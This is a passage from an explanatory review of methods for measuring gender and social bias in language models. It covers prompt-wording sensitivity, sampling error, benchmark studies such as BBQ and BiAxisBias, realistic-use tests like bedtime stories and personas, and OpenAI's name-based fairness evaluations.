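Part of the variation between templates came from how the researchers calculated the gap. GPT-2 rarely continues "wanted that" with any pronoun, so the probabilities of "he" and "she" are both small, and so is the difference between them. That difference was about 14 times larger after "cried because", even though "he" was only 1.5 times as likely as "she" there, compared with about 2.0 times after "wanted that". Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one, as Lum and colleagues did, would have removed this distortion, but some variation would have remained, since the ratio of "he" to "she" reached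 4.0 after "drove because".

Alnegheimish and colleagues proposed replacing templates with natural sentences, which they adapted from Wikipedia's descriptions of 893 professions. The average gaps were 0.04 to 0.06 with these sentences and 0.14 to 0.18 with the templates, but the researchers say it would be risky to call either evaluation more accurate. In the largest model, replacing the profession with "person" raised the gap in the natural sentences from 0.038 to 0.050, so it isn't clear that these prompts measured bias about occupations any better than the templates did.

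### Separating wording effects from sampling noise

An invented example shows how to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, the random variation between stories from the same prompt. Count each story about a man as +1 and each story about a woman as −1, so that the average is the skew. Each wording has an underlying skew, the value it would give with unlimited stories. Let *a* be the standard deviation of these underlying values across wordings, and *b* the standard deviation of individual stories from the same wording. With *T* templates and *n* stories from each,

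error variance = *a*²/*T* + *b*²/(*Tn*)

Only the second term shrinks when the researcher collects more stories from the same templates. Suppose that *a* is 0.20 and that *b* is 1, which is about right when men and women are equally common. A researcher who can afford 1,000 stories could divide them in several ways:

| Templates | Stories per template | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
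| 5 | 200 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.04 |

With one template, the variance is 0.04 + 0.001 = 0.041, almost all of it from the choice of wording. Using twenty templates reduces it to 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003 and costs no more to run.

A researcher who uses one template and considers only sampling noise would report a standard error of 0.03. If the measured skew were 0.20, the 95% confidence interval would appear to be 0.14 to 0.26. Including the variation between wordings widens it to about −0.20 to 0.60. Collecting more stories narrows the first interval but does not bring it closer to the average over wordings. Messing (2026) found the same problem in simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. As the number of test items grew, intervals that did not account for prompts and other design choices contained the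 true value less often.

The formula can also be used to estimate *a*. With 50 stories per template, sampling noise alone would give the template averages a standard deviation of 0.14. The wording effect raises this to about 0.24. Differences between templates therefore show that wording matters only if they are larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same template.

Comparing two models on the same templates is easier than measuring either one alone. If a wording raises both models' scores by 0.10, the difference between them does not change. A wording can change the comparison only if it affects the models differently, so scores can change a lot while the ranking of models stays almost the same.

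The calculation assumes that the templates are independent draws from a defined set of acceptable wordings. Twenty near-copies of one sentence would provide much less information than the formula implies. If every template shares a flaw, averaging does not remove its effect.

### Ten formats of one test

Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 26 open models on *BBQ* questions. The models had roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers used ten prompt formats but kept the passages, questions and answers the same. Two formats had no instruction, and the other eight paired each of four instructions with either capital or lower-case letters for the answer options.

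The researchers measured the difference between each model's highest and lowest bias scores across the ten formats. On gender questions where the passage leaves the answer open, this difference ranged from 2.5 to 21.8 percentage points. Adding four solved examples to the prompt reduced the largest difference to 1.8 points but increased Mistral-7B's from 11.7 to 20.3.

The models' rankings also changed. Hida and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the same gender questions, the values for pairs of formats ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. If no models are tied, a value of 0.43 means that the two formats put more than a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. When the passage did supply the answer, the lowest value was −0.09, so those two rankings were essentially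 unrelated. Solved examples raised the lowest values to just over 0.5.

Rewording the prompt also changed how well attempts to reduce bias worked. The researchers tried 12 added instructions, such as a note that the sentence does not rely on stereotypes, and ranked them by their effect in each prompt format. For one small model, Gemma2-2B, the correlation between two formats' rankings ranged from 0.60 to −0.42, depending on the pair. An instruction that worked well in one format could be among the worst in another. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that tests a single wording of such an instruction, including the one in *StereoTales*.

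Some of the instability probably arises because models have trouble with the task itself. One small Llama model's accuracy on the open passages differed by 66 points between formats, so it chose "unknown" far more often in some formats than in others. When a model rarely chooses "unknown", more of its answers can lean towards a stereotype. Larger models that understand the task in every format may give steadier scores. A study that tests more formats will also tend to find a wider gap between the highest and lowest scores. Hida and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and leave free-form writing for future research.

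### Changes in writing style

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, changed the style of the test sentences instead of the instructions. They used *CrowS-Pairs*, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other is nearly identical but names a different group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so a score of 50 means no overall preference. A program rewrote the sentences in a more formal or informal style, and three people checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

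Informal rewriting lowered the average score in all eight models, by 4.1 to 8.3 points. The largest fall was in LLaMA-2-13B, which started at 67.2. Formal rewriting also lowered the average in all eight, by 1.7 to 7.8 points. This shared fall suggests that rewriting of any kind made the pairs less effective at revealing a preference, since an effect of formality itself might be expected to move scores in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may have introduced artefacts. Paraphrasing the pairs with the same program, without changing their formality, would help to separate the effect of rewriting from that of formality.

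Smaller edits had little effect on the averages. Adding exclamation marks or openings such as "It's worth noting that:" changed them by less than 2 points, but scores for individual categories changed much more. That opening raised OPT-6.7B's sexual-orientation score by 14.3 points. *CrowS-Pairs* has only 84 pairs in this category, so the change corresponds to 12 pairs.

Gender was usually among the least affected categories, which is somewhat reassuring because most writing-task studies concern gender. Even so, LLaMA-2-7B's gender score fell by 8.7 points after informal rewriting. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to style, but their results are mixed. In the OPT family, informal rewriting lowered the smallest model's score by 8.0 points and the largest model's by 5.9. Hida and colleagues found no clear relation between size and sensitivity.

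These scores come from the probabilities that models assign to finished sentences, so the models did not write anything. The study shows that style can affect a bias measure even when the meaning stays the same, but the size of the effect may be quite different for stories.

### Equivalent questions and broader conditions

The most detailed study of this problem is by Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*. They selected 200 English statements expressing stereotypes, with 20 in each of ten categories such as age, religion, and gender combined with ethnicity. They then varied the prompts around these statements in four ways:

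- the task, such as completing a sentence or giving a rating
- the source of the belief, such as the media or a famous figure
- the role assigned to the model, such as a sociologist or a military officer
- the tone, such as sceptical or indignant

Each of the four had five versions, and each version had 20 templates. One neutral template brought the total to 401. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 641,600 responses. The bias score is the share of answers in which the model selects the stereotype.

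A separate experiment tested the effect of rewording alone. At temperature 0, the models had to answer yes or no to five versions of one question about each statement, including "Do you agree with this statement?", "Is this a statement you agree with?" and "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the model did not give the same answer to all five versions.

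Some of these changes would have happened without any rewording. Even at temperature 0, tiny numerical differences in how servers carry out the computation can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. Gan and colleagues therefore asked an identical question three times for 320 of the combinations, and the answer changed in 6.3% of them. With three different wordings, it changed in 10.5% on average. The difference is 4.25 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 7.5). Treating the eight models as a sample of possible models widens the interval to −0.5 to 9.0, which includes zero, so the result may not hold for other models.

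One wording, "Taking the statement as written", contributed a large share of the effect. Answers changed in 11.6% of cases on average among the sets of three that included it. Among the sets without it, they changed in 8.9% of cases, fairly close to the 6.3% for identical questions. The phrase "as written" could encourage a more literal reading of the statement, so this version is arguably not fully equivalent to the others, and much of the evidence for a wording effect depends on including it.

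These changes still moved the overall scores. The gap between a model's lowest-scoring and highest-scoring wordings was 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, and 14 points for LLaMA-3 70B. The models' rankings changed much less. Kendall's tau between a wording's ranking and the combined ranking was at least 0.93 for four of the wordings and 0.71 for "Taking the statement as written". Most of the models that changed places were in the middle of the ranking.

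This looks more stable than the rankings in Hida and colleagues' study, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Gan and colleagues compared each wording with an average that included it, whereas Hida and colleagues compared individual formats with one another. The models also differ greatly in size and age.

Changing the task also substantially affected how the models compared. When Gan and colleagues presented the statements in the style of four established bias tests, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. The results also depended on which part of a response the researchers counted. When a model had to give both an answer and an explanation, 34% of usable responses expressed the stereotype in one but not the other. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose "man" to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology, then explained that the claim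 was an inaccurate stereotype.

### Broad coverage at a fixed budget

Gan and colleagues also tested how best to use a limited number of responses. Their reference score averaged 360 templates from the 18 conditions that had a definite answer to count. They then simulated 10,000 small studies of each type, with 200 responses per model in every study.

| How the study uses its 200 responses | Average error in the score (percentage points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
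|---|---|---|
| One template for all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| All 18 conditions, with 11 or 12 statements each | 1.75 | 5.5% |

The models' reference scores averaged 14%, so an error of 10.63 points makes a single-template study nearly useless for estimating them. Repeating questions would hardly help, since the answers were nearly always identical. Broad coverage reduced the error by more than 80% at no extra cost. Carefully balancing the conditions was little better than selecting them at random.

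This improvement is more limited evidence about rewording than its size suggests, because the 18 conditions also differ in task, role and tone. A study with one template therefore misses much more than other phrasings of the same request. In the worst 2.5% of single-template studies, the error exceeded 51 points, far more than any change between the five equivalent questions. The broad samples also came from the same templates that defined the reference score, so they were almost certain to do well. The experiment doesn't show that they would predict behaviour under conditions outside the set.

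None of these bias experiments used free writing. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) studied how prompts affect open-ended answers, though they measured creativity rather than bias. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses to each. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in originality and models for 41%, which fits the idea that scores reflect the prompt about as much as the model. But prompts accounted for only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas, and models for 51%. Some prompts also went well beyond rewording, asking the model to adopt a creative persona or avoid generic ideas. The prompt's share evidently depends on what researchers score, and for bias in stories it could fall anywhere in this range.

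### Why a changing score can still measure something real

Suppose 75% of the nurses a model writes about are women under one prompt wording and 95% are under another. Both wordings produce mostly women, but the size of the imbalance is uncertain. Evidence that scores change with wording is a good reason not to report a single precise number, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the model associates nursing with women.

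Averages over many wordings can also be stable. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write about 212 political issues using 1,000 templates taken from real users' requests. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took one stance in at least half of its texts. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 issues. This shows that a tendency in free writing can persist across a very wide range of requests. However, the study measured stances on issues, not portrayals of groups, and up to half the texts on each of these issues could still take another position.

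Prompt wording doesn't always matter much. In a safety test that Messing analysed, three models judged whether responses were safe. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance by itself, and the choice of judge for 44%. A further 12% came from judges responding differently to different wordings. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied less and rankings agreed more closely. The paper studies task performance, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of bias, where a reworded answer may express a different attitude.

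### Who chooses the wordings

An average over wordings depends on which wordings are included. Of the eight models in *BiAxisBias*, GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest bias score under all five versions of the agreement question but the highest average score over 18 conditions, at 26%. A researcher who tested only careful paraphrases of one question would have found a very consistent result and drawn the opposite conclusion from the one the broader set supports.

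Gan and colleagues weighted all 18 conditions equally for broad coverage and say that these weights don't represent how often people use such prompts. The weights can change the result considerably. If one wording gives a score of 0.10 and another gives 0.50, their simple average is 0.30, but if 90% of users choose the first, the average user's score is 0.14. Röttger and colleagues avoid some of this arbitrariness by taking templates from recorded conversations and keeping users' spelling mistakes. Their set still represents only people who used those chat services in English.

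Being free to choose the prompt also makes it easier for researchers to get the result they prefer. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data, in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. Publishing all the prompt wordings before running the test would make this harder.

Averaging can also hide the prompts that do harm. If 19 wordings have a stereotype score of 0 and one has a score of 0.80, the average is only 0.04. Hida and colleagues report the difference between the highest and lowest scores partly to reveal such worst cases.

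A worst case is easy to exaggerate, though. In the invented example with 20 templates and 50 stories each, if every wording had an underlying skew of zero, the highest of the 20 measured values would still average about 0.26 by chance. The researcher should therefore generate new stories from the apparent worst template and report the second result. If the score is still high, its importance depends on how many people write such prompts and what they do with the texts.

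### Telling instability from dependence on context

Scores may differ between prompts because the measure is unreliable or because the model really behaves differently in different situations. Averaging across prompts removes these differences, which helps if they are noise but discards the most useful part of the result if they are real.

The design of *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) could help tell these apart. It asks each question ten times with the same wording, then in 30 versions that combine three tones with ten ways of describing a persona, and compares both kinds of variation with the differences between models. However, it puts tone and wording into a single figure, so if a model consistently answered differently in one tone, that pattern would appear as instability.

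A study of stories could separate the effect of a prompt's tone from the effect of its exact wording. The researcher would write 20 casual and 20 formal versions of the same request and collect 50 stories from each version. If scores varied as much among the casual versions as between the casual and formal ones, tone would explain little of the variation. If the casual versions clustered around one score and the formal versions around another, tone would be a plausible cause. The researcher would then predict the direction of the difference and test the prediction with new versions and new occupations. If the difference reappeared, it would be a property of the model's behaviour, and the two tones would need separate scores.

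## The view that bias should be measured in realistic uses

According to the third view, bias in a model matters because of what people do with its output, so a test should resemble the use that causes concern. A parent who asks a model for a bedtime story will probably read it to a child, and a designer who asks for an imaginary customer may plan a product around that customer. Nobody uses the probability that "he" follows "accountant is" in a similar way. Supporters of this view accept that scores depend on the prompt, and they recommend choosing prompts that people would really send for a particular purpose instead of averaging over every acceptable wording.

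Lum and colleagues make this argument most directly. They call standard benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived scenarios to bring out a simple link between a model's output and a social group. They propose tests based on "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects", or RUTEd (pronounced "rooted"), instead. They point out that Anthropic and Google have described a lower *BBQ* score as an improvement in bias, although few users would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. An artificial test could still be useful if its scores predicted bias in ordinary use, and Lum and colleagues tested whether this was true of one such test.

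### One short test and three longer tasks

The short test uses the probabilities of the words that could follow fragments like "accountant is". Lum and colleagues adapted it from BIG-bench, a large public collection of model tests, because it is easy to extend to longer texts. To turn a multiple-choice question into a story, they would have had to decide which words in the story matched which answer, and those decisions could have changed the result. They use the same 40 occupations and three metrics throughout.

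They compared the short test with three writing tasks:

- a bedtime story of up to 1,000 tokens, which might influence children's ideas about the jobs open to them
- a user persona of up to 150 tokens, a sketch of a fictional customer that companies use when deciding whose needs a product should meet
- a paragraph of up to 100 tokens for someone learning English, with many pronouns, which might influence how newcomers learn to talk about men and women at work

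The nine models were three sizes of Llama-2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B. The short test requires access to word probabilities, so the researchers could run it only on the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM models. For each metric, they ranked these seven models by their scores on the short test and again by their scores on each writing task. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau.

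| Writing task | Distance from parity | Skew | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12, and no metric or task has consistently positive correlations.

The researchers also considered someone who uses the short test to choose a model. Among the three Llama-2 models, this person would choose the 13B version on every metric. That version was the least biased in three of the nine realistic results, the number expected from choosing at random. Among all seven models, the one chosen using the short test was never the least biased. If the nine results were independent, random choices would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time, so this is not strong evidence that the short test does worse than chance.

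In these comparisons, the lowest score counts as the least biased, even when it is negative. A model that made nearly every character a woman would therefore count as less biased on skew than one with an even split. The correlations don't have this problem because they compare only the order of the models.

### What seven models can show

Spearman's correlation for *n* models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

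where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With seven models, this simplifies to 1 − (sum of *d*²)/56. If the two rankings differ only because three neighbouring pairs have swapped places, the sum is 6 and the correlation is 0.89. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the correlation must reach about 0.79, which allows a sum of at most 12. The highest value in the table, 0.57, corresponds to a sum of 24.

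If the true correlation were a moderate 0.6, a study of seven models would find a significant result only about one time in four, and it would take roughly 20 models to raise that chance to 80%. The observed correlation of 0.57 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.3 to 0.9, which is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one.

The nine correlations are more informative together. If the short test were a close substitute for all three tasks, with true correlations around 0.8, an average of 0.12 would be very unlikely. But the nine values are not independent, since the three metrics use the same texts and the seven models come from only two families. The data are good evidence that the short test does not predict results on the tasks near-perfectly, but only weak evidence that it does not predict them moderately well.

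Lum and colleagues conclude that there isn't yet evidence that standard benchmarks are reliable proxies for bias in real use. Their sample is small, but the conclusion holds because anyone relying on a proxy needs positive evidence that it works. The models are also several generations old, so the correlations could be much higher or lower for current ones.

### Ranking occupations instead of models

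A developer may want to know which occupations a model stereotypes, not which of several models is the most biased. Lum and colleagues tested this separately for each Llama-2 model by ranking the 40 occupations. With 40 items, a correlation of only about 0.31 is significant. These are the results when both the short test and the writing task use the average of ten prompt wordings:

| Metric | Llama-2 model | Bedtime stories | User personas | Language exercises |
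|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew | 7B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Skew | 13B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Skew | 70B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Stereotype score | 7B | −0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Stereotype score | 13B | −0.35 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Stereotype score | 70B | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

All nine correlations for skew are positive and significant. The short test therefore gives a reasonable idea of which occupations a model associates more with men or with women. Housekeepers and receptionists skewed strongly female in both kinds of test, while construction workers and carpenters skewed strongly male. The short test exaggerated the skew of the most female occupations compared with the writing tasks, and made some occupations in the middle, such as lawyer and baker, look more male.

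The negative stereotype correlations for bedtime stories seem to contradict this, but a general preference for one gender could explain them. Suppose a model favours men overall in the short test, with a skew of −0.2 for nurses and 0.8 for mechanics, but favours women in the stories, with skews of −0.9 and 0.1. Nurses are more often female than mechanics in both. But the order of the stereotype scores reverses, from 0.2 for nurses and 0.8 for mechanics in the short test to 0.9 and 0.1 in the stories. The high correlations for personas and language exercises could also come from an overall preference that those tasks share with the short test. Skew is therefore a better guide to whether two tests agree about occupations.

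Lum and colleagues describe the occupation correlations as mostly close to zero, which fits their full set of 108 values better than the 18 above. Many of the low values come from comparing a single wording of one test with the average over ten wordings of the other. For language exercises written by Llama-2 7B, for example, the skew correlation is 0.68 when both tests use one wording and 0.66 when both use ten, but −0.07 and 0.20 when one test uses one wording and the other uses ten. It is hard to see why mixing would make such a difference, but a mismatch in the order of the occupations would produce this pattern, so it would be worth recalculating these values from the original data.

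### Agreement among the realistic tasks

If realistic tasks measured one general tendency, they should rank models similarly. Across the nine models, the correlation averaged over the three metrics was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. With nine models, a single correlation is significant only if it reaches about 0.70, so these figures can't rule out a moderate relationship.

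Lum and colleagues take this as a reason to test each use separately. But if bias in bedtime stories is a poor predictor of bias in personas, it might also be a poor predictor of bias in bedtime stories that parents request differently. Testing each use separately only works if results carry over much better within a use than between uses.

There is some evidence that realistic tasks are less sensitive to wording. In the three Llama-2 models, results varied significantly less among ten wordings of one realistic task than among ten wordings of the short test, one of which added "for" after "is". This may be because the realistic task's longer prompts provide more context, so changing a word or two makes less difference. Even so, requests for a "nighttime tale" sometimes gave different results from requests for a "bedtime story".

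The researchers also checked whether a model had written nearly the same text 30 times, which would make its scores look more certain than they were. They used a program to find the most similar sets among 10,800 Llama-2 texts, then read those sets and a random selection of others. Even the most similar sets contained varied texts.

The tasks are only partly realistic. The persona prompt asks for the person's gender, and the language exercise asks for many pronouns. Both requests are plausible, but they also lead the model to include the information the researchers need to count, and real users may leave them out. Lum and colleagues say they have not validated the tasks for practical decisions. They write that a teacher who wants balanced examples should test the model on the exercises he or she intends to use.

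### OpenAI's study of users' names

Lum and colleagues relied on media reports to identify common uses because little public data existed. A company that runs a chatbot can study its users' actual requests, as *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) did with ChatGPT conversations. "First-person" fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards people the user assesses with it, such as job applicants.

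ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations. The researchers took the first message of a stored conversation and generated new responses to it, changing only the remembered name. They then showed GPT-4o two responses, such as one for John and one for Amanda, without saying which was which, and asked whether giving one to women and the other to men would reflect a harmful stereotype. The final measure is the rate of harmful stereotypes for the actual assignment minus the rate for the reverse assignment, so random differences tend to cancel out, as they do in the stereotype score for stories. GPT-4o also analysed the private conversations and reported only overall patterns, so the researchers did not have to read them.

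OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the study, reports harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall and up to around 1% in some domains with older models. The study covered 66 tasks in nine domains and six models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, while all newer models were below 1% on every task. Answer quality did not differ with the user's name.

The prompt "Write a story" had the highest rate of stereotypes. Open-ended tasks with long responses generally had higher rates, probably because the model has more to invent, such as the names, jobs and personalities of a story's characters. ChatGPT wrote female main characters more often for users with female-sounding names. OpenAI notes that some users might welcome such differences and others might not.

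The low rates are compatible with the much stronger patterns in studies of invented characters. In OpenAI's study, the name belongs to the user, and the measure detects only differences between the responses that different users receive. If a model made every nurse a woman for every user, John and Amanda would receive equally stereotyped stories and the measured rate would be zero.

An overall rate of bias depends on the mix of requests and, like an average over prompt wordings, can hide a much higher rate for one kind of request. A later OpenAI study found political bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This figure is useful for estimating how often users encounter political bias, but it is of little use for judging how the model handles political questions, since most requests presumably have nothing to do with politics.

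GPT-4o's judgements about gender matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower on race and ethnicity. Even a few errors per hundred judgements could obscure a rate of 0.1%, unless the errors are equally common in both directions. The measured rates were lower for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes, perhaps partly because GPT-4o failed to recognise some racial stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues also say they could not determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

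### From typical requests to difficult ones

OpenAI made the name test part of its regular evaluations, but has since changed it. The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes a version in which a user gives a name in a greeting and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini often gave biased responses to them. GPT-4o still rates the responses. OpenAI considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as typical traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use.

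| Model | Estimated rate in normal use | Result on the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two, so the figures show no clear trend. They can't be compared with the 0.1% from 2024 because the prompts and conversation format differ and the new estimate depends on dividing by ten.

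Difficult prompts make it easier to detect differences between models, because a test with a rate near zero needs an enormous number of responses to reveal them. But the prompts were difficult for GPT-4o mini, and a newer model may have trouble with other requests that the set doesn't include. The factor of ten may also be wrong for a newer model, which OpenAI could check by running that model on both the difficult prompts and a random sample of current requests. The later card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 still includes the test.

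Real use can also involve longer conversations. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play the user in conversations with six other models. Each conversation began with a question related to a stereotype such as "women are emotional", and the simulated user wrote each further question in response to the model's last answer. All six models had higher bias rates in these conversations than when asked a single direct question. The researchers counted a conversation as biased if any answer in it was, so part of the gap may come from the conversations having more answers. If each answer had a 5% chance of being biased, about 23% of five-answer conversations would contain at least one biased answer. The share of biased answers did not rise steadily as the conversations continued.

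The comparison between models also depended on how the researchers produced the user's questions. OLMo 3 7B had a relatively high rate on an older test with questions written in advance, but a lower rate when the questions responded to its answers. The two tests differ in other ways, so the change in how questions were produced may not be the cause. The researchers also say that their method does not faithfully simulate real users, because the questions deliberately stay close to a stereotype.

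### What people try when they look for bias

Researchers can also find relevant prompts by asking people outside the field to write them. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-week competition in autumn 2023 for students, staff and faculty at a US university. The 52 participants submitted 75 prompts that had produced what they considered biased output. The best four won cash prizes of up to $1,000.

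Participants often drew on personal knowledge or on groups they expected models to overlook. One asked for ten love stories and received none about a gay couple. Another compared images of academics at a conference with images of academics at a computer science conference, then added that the academics were winning awards, and the resulting images showed only men. Others asked for a scene of somebody harassing an engineer, or asked about gifts, household chores and retirement hobbies. These prompts are more varied than the occupation prompts in most studies, and several resemble requests people might make without thinking about bias.

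Asking for ten stories at once lets an ordinary user look for a pattern, but ten is a small sample. If 5% of a model's love stories were about gay couples, ten independent stories would include no gay couples 60% of the time. Stories written in a single response are also not independent, since the earlier ones are in the model's context and may lead it to vary the later ones.

Guo and colleagues tried to reproduce 66 of the prompts with nine models and succeeded with 53. For each of the 31 prompts that asked for text, they generated ten texts from each model and counted the prompt as reproduced if a language model judged at least one of the 90 texts to be biased. This criterion was very lenient. If the judge wrongly labelled just 2% of unbiased texts as biased, there would be an 84% chance of at least one error among 90 unbiased texts. The average rates are more informative. The judge labelled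 between 17% and 29% of texts as biased, depending on the model that wrote them.

The participants were not typical users. The researchers interviewed nine of them, including people in informatics, computer science and human-computer interaction, and the prizes rewarded participants for finding bias. Their prompts are therefore useful for discovering problems that researchers haven't considered, but not for estimating how often such problems occur in everyday use.

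### Cost and comparability

The main practical objection to realistic tests is that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and nobody can build a good test for each. If every company and school designed its own test, the scores would not be comparable, and nobody could easily tell whether models were improving. A developer could also choose uses in which its model does well. A standard test such as *BBQ* is inexpensive and uses the same questions for every model.

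Generating the texts is a small part of the work. Lum and colleagues' three tasks require 3,600 texts per model at 30 texts per occupation, or at most 1.5 million tokens. Most of the work is done by people, who must decide which uses matter, identify what could go wrong and check that the scores are accurate. With a standard test, this work can be done once for many users, who get comparable scores. But those scores are of little use to a school choosing a story-writing tool if they don't predict bias in the stories it will get.

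A shared set of realistic tests would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could select common uses from public records of conversations and publish fixed prompts and scoring rules. Organisations with unusual or sensitive uses could add their own tests. One possible source is WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that Lum and colleagues recommend for future work. OpenAI's private conversations are probably a better sample of how people use ChatGPT, but outsiders can't repeat a study that depends on them. OpenAI has published the system messages from its name study, so others can run similar experiments with their own prompts.

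Researchers and developers could still use a short test to find occupations with strong associations, then examine realistic texts about them. In Llama-2, the occupations with the strongest associations in the short test tended to have strong ones in the writing tasks too. Lum and colleagues also accept that standard benchmarks remain useful, but advise against relying on them to choose a model.

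### Evidence about effects on people

Neither Lum and colleagues nor OpenAI measured how the texts affected the people who read or used them. Stereotyped bedtime stories could plausibly limit children's ambitions, but using a realistic prompt doesn't show that they do. To settle whether realistic tests are better, researchers would need to show how test scores relate to bias in everyday output, and how that output affects people.

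Researchers could compare a short test with a realistic one by giving both to 20 or more models, then measuring bias in texts that the same models wrote in response to users' own requests. The better test would be the one that more accurately predicted the bias in those texts. Its predictions would have to hold for new users and new wordings, since any test can be adjusted to fit results that are already known.

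The second step requires experiments with people. Researchers could randomly assign families to story collections that differ in how often characters' jobs match gender stereotypes but are otherwise similar. After several weeks, interviewers who did not know which stories each child had heard would ask the children which jobs girls and boys can do. A simple comparison would need about 390 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. An experiment with personas could be quicker. Researchers would give designers different sets of imaginary customers and record whose needs their product plans addressed.

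With several collections, the experiment could also show which metric matters. For example, children might respond to the share of female engineers but not to the overall balance of boys and girls. If scores on the short test predicted such effects as well as scores on realistic tasks did, there would be little reason to run the realistic tasks. If only the realistic scores predicted them, a good result on a short test would not be a reason to consider a model safe for that use.

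## Does the kind of task change the result?

A model that looks biased in one kind of task may look much less biased in another, as the weak correlations between results on bedtime stories, personas and language exercises suggest. This could happen for three reasons. The model may really behave differently when it writes a story than when it completes a sentence. The tasks may allow different answers. A model has to choose a gender if a blank accepts only "male" or "female", but in a story it can call the main character "the nurse" throughout. Or the researchers may have calculated the scores differently, so that the same behaviour produces different numbers.

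How researchers should handle a difference between tasks depends on its cause. If the model's behaviour changes with the task, each task needs its own score. If the tasks differ only in the answers they allow, a study should also report how often the model avoided choosing. If the difference comes from the calculation, it should disappear when researchers apply one formula to all the texts.

### Completions, stories and news in three languages

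*Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three tasks using 89,253 outputs from 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4. The study covered 18 occupations, such as cashier, nurse and surgeon, in English, French and Chinese. The researchers aimed for 50 outputs from each model for every combination of occupation, language and task, but only nine models supplied French texts.

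The completion task gave the model an occupation followed by "is" and a blank, which it had to fill from a fixed list of labels such as "male" and "woman". In the other two tasks, the model wrote freely, producing a story in one and a news item in the other, and an automated reader then recorded the main character's gender.

In English, the models' stereotype scores were about 0.5 to 0.8 for completions and 0.1 to 0.4 for stories. For news they were close to zero, which could suggest that the models had stopped favouring either gender. In fact, women predominated in the news items, with a skew below −0.6. (Feng and colleagues subtract men from women, so they report this as a positive number.)

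The two results are compatible because of how the stereotype score works. The list has eight occupations associated with women and ten associated with men, so a model that made every character a woman would score (8 − 10)/18, or −0.11. Suppose a model has a skew of −0.6 and a stereotype score of zero. On average, women would then lead men by 68 percentage points in occupations associated with women and by 54 in those associated with men. The news items therefore show a strong general preference for women, with little difference between occupations.

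The other languages had different patterns. In French, the tasks differed mainly in skew. Men were more common in the stories, with a skew above 0.4, while women were more common in the completions and news. In Chinese, results from the three tasks largely overlapped, with stereotype scores of about 0.2 to 0.7.

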